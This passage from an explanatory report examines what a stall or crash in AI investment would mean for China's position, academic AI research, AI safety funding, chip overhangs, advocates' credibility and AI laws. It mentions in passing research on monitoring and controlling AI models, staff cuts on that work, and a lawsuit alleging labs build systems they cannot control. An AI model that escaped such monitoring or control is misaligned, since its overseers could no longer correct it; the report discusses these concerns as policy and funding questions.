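Chatham House also argues that China would gain in the long run. Chinese AI developers have state as well as private funding, and they favour smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download. If American companies narrowed their focus to rich customers and defence work, Chinese systems could become the standard across poorer countries, as Chinese phones and solar panels have. The argument is plausible as far as price goes. A funding cut in the United States could also delay American labs' next big advances by a year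 or more, giving Chinese labs time to catch up if their own funding held.

But part of the case is out of date, because Chatham House assumed in December 2025 that language models had reached a plateau, and they have improved greatly since. American labs would also keep the models they had already trained, and a world slowdown would hurt China's exporters. The crash of 2000 began in the United States and hurt American companies most, yet Google and Amazon went on to dominate much of the internet.

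Foreign buyers did get undersea cable from that crash, but Washington limited who could buy it. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong had joined the Singaporean bid for Global Crossing, but withdrew in 2003 after American officials raised security objections. A Chinese company that tried to buy a bankrupt AI data centre in the United States would probably face similar objections.

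## What would a stall do to AI researchers and their choice of research?

A crash would make chips cheaper to rent, which would help university researchers. But most of the people who build leading AI models work for companies whose budgets depend on investors who expect the models to keep improving. A stall would probably shrink the largest training runs first and send some researchers towards other methods. Progress on those methods would depend on whether investors moved their money within AI or took it out.

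### Where AI research happens, and who pays for it

Companies build nearly all notable AI models, although universities write most of the papers. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them on their own, and universities made one. In 2024, academics wrote 68 percent of AI papers and companies wrote 11.5 percent, excluding authors with no known employer. Epoch AI picks the notable models partly for setting new records, so the list favours developers with big budgets.

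Cost explains much of the gap. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 on its first transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and almost $200 million in 2023 on Gemini Ultra.

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in a 2023 Science paper, which MIT Sloan describes, that companies were already taking over basic AI research before ChatGPT. The table gives some of their figures and Epoch AI's estimate for supercomputers.

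| Companies' share of | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New American AI PhDs, by first job | 21 percent in 2004 | almost 70 percent in 2020 |
| The largest AI models | 11 percent in 2010 | 96 percent in 2021 |
| Papers at leading AI conferences, counting any with a company co-author | 22 percent in 2000 | 38 percent in 2020 |
| Computing power in AI supercomputers | 40 percent in 2019 | about 80 percent in 2025 |

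Newer hiring figures cover all of computing. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* of North American university departments that award computing PhDs, 90 percent of responding departments had lost at least one faculty member. In the association's long-running sample, 61.4 percent of new PhDs with known jobs joined companies in 2025, up slightly from 60.4 percent in 2020. The boom did not noticeably speed up the move to industry, at least across computing as a whole.

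American public funding is small by comparison and has become less certain. The NSF, which pays for much of the country's university research in computing, has about $9 billion a year for all the sciences. The four largest cloud companies planned to invest about $2 billion a day in 2026, though mostly in buildings and chips, not research. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress kept most of the budget for 2026, but by then universities had begun to admit fewer students. AIP's *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of new physics graduate students fell by 7 to 9 percent. More than half of the programmes that deliberately admitted fewer students gave lost or uncertain federal funding as a key reason.

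Young scientists have become gloomier too. AAU, an association of American research universities, describes a survey in which the share who expected to stay in academia fell from 66 to 44 percent in six months. Respondents gave their earlier expectations from memory, so the real fall may have been smaller.

### How neural networks survived the last AI winter

After the market for expert systems collapsed, attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, according to *Between the Booms*, Haigh's history of the period in Communications of the ACM. Attendance reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left the field in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for doctoral students and postdocs.

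With expert systems out of favour, researchers tried other approaches. Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without planning first. Judea Pearl at the University of California developed networks that calculate how strongly new evidence should change a belief. Senator (2026) writes in *Implications for AI Research* that case-based reasoning, which adapts the solution of an old problem to a new one, dominated the main American AI conference in 1990.

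Most AI researchers had given up on neural networks long before the slump began. By the 1980s AI textbooks had stopped covering them. The people who still worked on them were mostly in engineering, physics and psychology, and called their subject pattern recognition or machine learning.

1. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a way to train networks with several layers. It measures the error in a network's answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.
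2. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, used such networks to read handwritten digits. The US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes, supplied the training data. In 1996 the technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines. Yann LeCun was one of its creators.
3. Hinton moved to Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. From 2004 a Canadian research institute, CIFAR, paid for a small programme that he led.
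4. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a network that ran on graphics chips. Sales to video-game players had made those chips cheap.

Each sponsor had its own reason to fund the research, whether or not AI was fashionable. Even so, AlexNet came 26 years after the training method, largely because networks needed more data and computing power than researchers could get.

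### Students after 2000

The internet crash affected students more visibly than the AI winter had. In its surveys of departments that award PhDs, the Computing Research Association counted about 16,000 new computer science majors in autumn 2000 and about 7,900 in autumn 2007. Bachelor's degrees in the subject fell later, from about 14,200 in 2003–04 to about 8,000 in 2006–07, because students who had enrolled before the crash were still graduating.

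The number of PhDs the same departments awarded, however, rose from about 850 in 2001–02 to nearly 1,800 five years later. With fewer good jobs on offer, more graduates stayed at university. Universities could afford to take them, as the NSF's budget grew from about $4 billion in 2000 to more than $5 billion in 2003.

This time enrolments started falling while investment was still rising. In the Computing Research Association's long-running sample of departments, new computer science enrolments in autumn 2025 fell 12.9 percent from a year earlier for bachelor's degrees and 15 percent for doctorates. The National Student Clearinghouse, which tracks nearly all American universities, found that total computer science enrolment at four-year colleges fell 8.1 percent, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Fewer students choose computer science*. Another Computing Research Association count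 shows new bachelor's majors almost flat, so the undergraduate decline is less certain than the other figures suggest.

Despite the doctoral decline, foreign applications for computing PhDs rose 88 percent between 2022 and 2025, and American ones rose 44 percent. Universities probably had less money for places, and some foreign students could not get visas. In a slump, laid-off engineers might want to return to university, as they did after 2001, and find fewer places. Turning applicants away now also means fewer new researchers in the early 2030s.

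### What would shrink first

A lab that had stopped getting better results from bigger models would probably cut computing before staff, because computing costs far more. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Cutting that by 20 percent would have saved about $2 billion, while laying off 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year would have saved $250 million over the same quarter. Many researchers would therefore keep their jobs but have fewer chips for experiments. Those who specialise in larger training runs would have the least to do, and work on getting more out of a fixed amount of computing would become more valuable.

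University groups depend on companies in ways that a stall would affect differently:

- **Cash grants** would be easy for a company to cut, and a group that lost one would probably admit fewer doctoral students.
- **Free computing** might survive. In 2024 the NSF opened a trial of a national computing service for researchers, to which Nvidia promised $30 million of technology and Microsoft $20 million of credits. Giving away time on idle chips costs a company little, so a glut could even make such gifts more generous.
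- **Access to models** depends on how the developer released them. A group that reaches a model through the company's own servers may have to pay more, or lose it when the company retires it. A group that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them for as long as it likes. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through their servers, the most common kind of release.

Cheap chips would let universities do more, but only up to a point. Renting 1,000 chips for a month takes 720,000 chip-hours, which would cost $720,000 at a dollar an hour and $288,000 at 40 cents. Some groups could afford the smaller amount. But if the same discount applied to the whole cost of a model like Gemini Ultra, the model would still cost about $80 million, and newer models cost more.

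### Who already funds the rivals

Several rival approaches already have backers, many of whom also pay for language models. AMI Labs, LeCun's company, raised $1.03 billion for world models from venture capital firms and companies including Nvidia. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded to build models of three-dimensional space, raised about $1 billion in early 2026. The design-software company Autodesk supplied $200 million of that, and Nvidia also invested in World Labs. Google DeepMind funds its Genie world models from Alphabet's revenue.

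DARPA started a programme in 2022 to fund the hybrid of neural networks and rules that Marcus favours. The labs also pay for a version of this work when they improve the software around their models, which costs much less than training a new one. Hybrid work is therefore the alternative most likely to grow in a stall, even if money is short.

Together, the two start-ups have raised less than 3 percent of what Anthropic must pay for computing and infrastructure in the year to September 2027. The gap matters less while their experiments are small, since a world model with 15 million adjustable numbers costs little to train, but it would matter much more if world models also turned out to need scale.

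Rival approaches would gain the most if language models stalled while investors still had money, because investors would have a reason to look elsewhere. In a bust without a stall, rival approaches would probably lose out. Language models would still perform best, and investors with less to spend would favour labs with paying customers over start-ups with few or none. A slump like the one in the 1990s, when a method had failed and money was short, would strengthen the case for rival approaches but reduce their funding.

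### Would a slump improve the science?

Haigh thinks AI became more interesting after people stopped caring about it. Two general conferences dominated the field in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers had spread across about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots and computer vision. The standard textbook from 1995 onwards covered a range of approaches and gave one of its 27 chapters to neural networks.

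Today's field looks narrower. Senator counted the papers at the main American AI conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in their titles:

| Year | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 72 |
| 2025 | 264 |

The conference accepted roughly 3,000 papers in 2025, so 264 is about 9 percent of them. Counting by title misses many papers that use language models, but even a much higher share would leave room for other work. Cost may put more pressure on what people study. In beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, Ahmed says that many researchers he spoke to had dropped lines of work because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete with companies.

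The 1990s are weaker evidence that a slump helps research than they first appear, because the ideas that did well then began before the slump. Pearl was working on his networks by the mid-1980s, and the new way of training neural networks came out in 1986, the year AI conferences peaked. IBM had started using statistics to recognise speech in the 1970s, when it hoped to sell more large computers. By 1984 its system could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, though each sentence took a large computer all night. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in most research on language. The slump probably helped these ideas spread by discrediting the older ones, but other sponsors had paid for the early work.

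The harm is harder to measure. Haigh gives no figure for the students and postdocs who left AI, and the people who left rarely appear in its histories. A slump now would also threaten established researchers, because a tenured professor can wait out a bad decade and a company employee usually can't. Companies have also become more secretive. They wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, and developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. If a lab closed, much of what its staff had learned might never reach anyone else.

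Growth in computing power may not help AI recover this time. Through the 1990s, computers kept getting faster and cheaper whatever happened to AI, because offices, households and game players bought them. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, so a long slump in AI could slow the development of the hardware that later AI systems would need.

The 1990s slump is also a poor guide because governments paid for most of the AI research it affected. A researcher who lost one grant could rename the project and apply to another programme, and DARPA still had money for other kinds of computing. Companies can lose their funding faster, but the richest could support unfashionable research for longer than any agency did, since a project costing $100 million a year would take up a tiny share of Alphabet's budget. AT&T supported unfashionable work on neural networks at Bell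 Labs, and the researchers there published their methods. The rest of the field would benefit much less from a company that kept a promising idea secret.

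## What would a stall mean for AI safety work and regulation?

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems do things nobody wanted. A stall would give researchers more time. But many of their donors made their money in technology and own shares in AI companies, so a stall that came with a crash would also cut research funding. A slowdown that labs or governments chose could leave that funding intact.

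### Who pays for safety research?

The largest labs employ their own safety researchers but rarely publish what they spend on them. Some AI companies also support outside researchers. The start-up Thinking Machines, for example, offered up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Governments run institutes that test models, and Britain's began in 2023 with £100 million of public money. A fall in share prices would affect these institutes only indirectly, through tax revenue and politics.

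Philanthropies publish the most about their spending. The sums below come from *AI safety funder bulletin*, and many are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors it advises |
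| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Seven others | about $60 million | about $150 million | Mixed |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion | |

The totals count some money twice, because funders also give to one another. Even so, funding has grown enormously. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that all spending on AI safety in 2017 came to about $9 million. But Anthropic spent $1.8 billion on compute in about 17 days of the third quarter of 2026.

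A few funders support many of the same AI safety groups. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main backers (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026).

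In *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit critical of Anthropic, calls Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of the field and argues that safety groups hold back from criticising the company for fear of losing money. The table does not support "sole funder", but Coefficient Giving's main donors did invest early in Anthropic, so the conflict of interest is real.

### What a crash would do to the money

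Austin Chen, who founded the grants platform Manifund, asked colleagues how likely the leading labs were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports that one colleague passed on Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have a lot of money in AI, but outsiders don't know exactly how much.

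A rough estimate therefore has to rest on guesses. Suppose the labs lose 80 percent of their value and other shares fall 45 percent, as in the Bank of England's scenario. Suppose also that the donors behind Coefficient Giving and Longview hold half their wealth in the labs, the smaller funders hold ordinary shares, and all of them cut giving in proportion to their losses.

1. Coefficient Giving's and Longview's donors lose 62.5 percent, so their $1.35 billion falls to about $506 million.
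2. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million falls to $50 million.
3. The others' $180 million falls to about $99 million.
4. The total is about $655 million, 63 percent below the 2026 plans but still above what funders gave in 2025.

If the big donors held only a quarter of their wealth in the labs, the total would be about $770 million. Very rich donors could also keep giving at the old rate for years. Losing a funder altogether would be worse. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had financed a large charitable fund for this kind of work, and the fund's staff resigned within days of the exchange's collapse in November 2022.

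Much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Even if the shares fell 80 percent, the pledge would be worth about $22 billion, equal to 12 years of AI safety funding at the 2026 rate.

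Safety research will get only part of this money, though, because the new donors also care about global poverty, animal welfare and other causes. The founders can withdraw their pledges, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a crash before then would reduce how much they could give.

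Some donors hold AI shares as a form of "mission hedging," which means owning assets that gain value when the problem you care about gets worse. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and they have more to spend on safety, while a stall would leave them with less money but also less need for it. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, discusses the strategy in *AI stocks could crash*. One commenter there wants donors to sell, because people who profit from AI companies will be reluctant to oppose them. Todd shares that worry, but thinks donors who avoided AI shares would give up more than 90 percent of their returns in the futures where the money matters most.

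The hedge works only if share prices and the danger from AI fall together. If share prices crashed but AI progress didn't stall, donors would lose money while the models kept improving. The autumn of 2026 looked more like that than like a stall.

### How much would extra time be worth?

Some researchers want a slowdown. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board who speaks only for himself, argues that labs should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop safely later. In September, Amodei proposed a slowdown of a year or two for similar reasons.

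The usefulness of the extra time depends on how much work people can do in it. On the earlier estimate, halving the growth of training compute would double the wait for a 160-hour time horizon, from about 14 months to 28. The table combines those dates with the funding estimates above.

| | Months until the milestone | Safety funding per year | Total before the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boom continues | 14 | $1.8 billion | $2.1 billion |
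| Labs slow down by choice | 28 | $1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Money runs out | 28 | $0.65 billion | $1.5 billion |

On these assumptions, a slowdown caused by a crash doubles the time but leaves less money in total than if the boom had continued. The figures leave out spending by labs and governments, and a deep crash might delay the milestone by much more than 14 months. Some work, such as passing laws or watching how a model behaves over a year, also needs time more than money. But the gap between a chosen and a forced slowdown is large enough to remain even if the figures are off by a good deal.

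Safety staff at the labs have lost out even in good years. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a team working on controlling superhuman AI, then disbanded the team within a year. 80,000 Hours (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three staff who were working to ensure its models' behaviour could be monitored. A slump would add to this pressure. Work that helps sell products, such as stopping a model from leaking customers' data, would probably survive, and so would work that laws require. Research on dangers that no current model poses would be easier to cut.

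In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, LessWrong user joec suggests that AI researchers who lost their jobs could move into safety. Some would if safety groups could pay them, but hiring 100 at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, about as much as FAR.AI secured in 2025. Safety groups would also be asking for that money when donors had less to give.

A stall might also reduce racing, because a lab has less reason to hurry when nobody is pulling ahead. That argument is strongest if the methods stop working, since every lab would then be stuck. If American labs stalled only for lack of money, Chinese labs could catch up, and the race would get closer.

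### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of chips much larger than current methods can use well. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that reaching AGI sooner might be safer, partly because there would be less of an overhang. After a long stall, someone who found a better method could run it on all those chips at once.

Suppose a lab discovers a promising method using 1,000 chips and wants to try it on 100,000, which is 6.6 doublings. At the recent pace of two doublings a year, scaling up would take more than three years, and the lab could study the models it made on the way. If a bankrupt neocloud had 100,000 idle chips in one place, the lab could make the jump in months. AlexNet benefited from cheap existing chips in this way in 2012.

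But chips age, and companies order fewer in a slump. Suppose chips last five years and purchases had been growing 1.9-fold a year before the slump. The table shows the stock of working chips as a percentage of the stock when the slump began.

| Years into the lull | Buying stops | Buying keeps growing 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 190 |
| 2 | 89 | 361 |
| 3 | 75 | 686 |
| 4 | 49 | 1,303 |

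A boom leaves behind mostly new chips, so the stock shrinks slowly at first. If buying stopped completely, three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years, but none would after five. A new method could therefore spread quickly if it arrived in the second year of a bust, but would face a chip shortage if it arrived in the sixth. The stock would never exceed its size at the start of the lull. Idle chips scattered over dozens of sites are also of limited use, because the largest training runs need fast connections between chips.

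The overhang argument is stronger against a deliberate pause in which investors keep buying chips. During a two-year pause, the stock of chips would grow 3.6-fold. A six-week pause, the length of Anthropic's November delay, would add only about 8 percent. Governments that wanted a long pause could reduce the problem by limiting chip purchases as well as training.

Methods can also keep improving during a pause. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* makes this point about the November votes against data centres, since engineers can make models more capable without new computing power. A reader of Todd's blog argues, in effect, that a burst would slow this too, because better methods also depend on growth in investment and in the number of researchers.

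### Would anyone still listen to the warnings?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks safety advocates have more to lose from a crash than the labs do. The advocates earned their reputation by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than most people expected, so a crash would make them look wrong even if the models kept improving. In *Bubble Politics*, written after GPT-5's disappointing reception in 2025, he advises them to say little after a crash and return when interest recovers. He thinks telling a policymaker "I never said the bubble wouldn't burst" will only remind them of what the advocate did say.

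Remmelt, who posts on the EA Forum, a website for people interested in effective charity, draws the opposite conclusion in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, which argues for campaigning hardest while the industry is weak. In 2024 he put the chance of a large fall in AI investment within five years above 80 percent. A commenter doubted that the opportunity would come, because the American government might support its AI companies at almost any cost to stay ahead of China.

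Zvi Mowshowitz expects people to call those who warned about 2027 "discredited" if the year passes quietly. In *AI #194*, he accepts that they should lose some credibility, but only about as much as a pollster who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won. Simple arithmetic supports this. If a forecaster gives a 45 percent chance of a dramatic change in 2027 and a sceptic gives 2 percent, a year without one favours the sceptic by less than 2 to 1, because the forecaster had given that result a 55 percent chance and the sceptic 98 percent. Against a forecaster who had been 95 percent sure of the change, it would favour the sceptic by nearly 20 to 1.

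Advocates could still misuse that defence. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* raises the concern that some will explain away any failed prediction, for instance by saying that safety measures slowed AI down. One reply to the post agrees that advocates will lose some credibility, but argues that even a one-in-ten chance that current methods lead to AGI justifies their work. That is a good argument, but it would be less persuasive to a legislator who had heard only the most dramatic forecasts.

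The November sell-off partly tested Leicht's theory, and the evidence so far counts against it. The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing the company of recklessness, and more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have since signed it. But the models were still improving and share prices soon began to recover, so policymakers had little reason to think the warnings had failed, which makes the sell-off a weaker test than a long stall would be.

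A lab that cannot pay for its next training run can present the delay as a responsible choice, so its claim to be slowing down voluntarily deserves less trust than the same claim from a lab with ample cash. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports the suspicion that calls to pace AI came from a wish to cut capital spending. Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after its listing, so lack of money probably did not force its November delay.

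### Do AI laws depend on the boom?

Most of the duties that current laws place on the leading labs would still apply in a slump, because the labs are now far above the size thresholds.

| Law | Who faces the strictest duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk, usually because training took more than 10^25 calculations | Assess and reduce the risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
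| California's SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 calculations and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same group as in California | Publish safety protocols, report serious incidents within 72 hours |

Anthropic's revenue would have to fall by more than 99 percent from its third-quarter rate to drop below the threshold of $500 million a year. A slump could more plausibly exempt smaller developers, such as a start-up whose annual sales fell from $600 million to $400 million. Some developers never reach the threshold, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything.

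The compute thresholds have a different weakness. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued through a slump, then two years after a lab trained a model with 10^26 calculations, another developer could match it with about 1.25 × 10^25. That would fall below the state laws' thresholds and barely exceed the European one. The training would take about 9 million hours of Nvidia H100 time at 40 percent of the chip's top speed. At 40 cents an hour, which a buyer of bankrupt stock might charge, that would cost about $3.5 million. Staff and failed experiments would add to the cost, but a crash could let many more companies build models that would have been at the frontier two years earlier. The European Commission can also designate models below its threshold, so the EU is better prepared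 for this than the states.

A slump would have more effect on whether governments enforce these laws or pass new ones. During the boom, the industry's main argument against regulation was that America must not fall behind China. In a slump, it could argue that rules would put struggling companies out of business, and legislators worried about jobs might agree. The maximum EU fine would also fall with a developer's revenue, because it is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

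Past crashes have often led to more regulation. Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after the crash of 1929, and passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts in July 2002, days after WorldCom went bankrupt. These laws partly support Remmelt's view, but they dealt with the financial abuses that the crashes had exposed. After an AI crash, Congress would be more likely to act on hidden debt and circular financing than on the danger of losing control of AI.

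Courts could act without any new law. On 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, arguing that the companies are already breaking the law by developing AI systems they cannot control. The case does not depend on share prices, and if it succeeded it could force labs to slow down even if they still had plenty of money.
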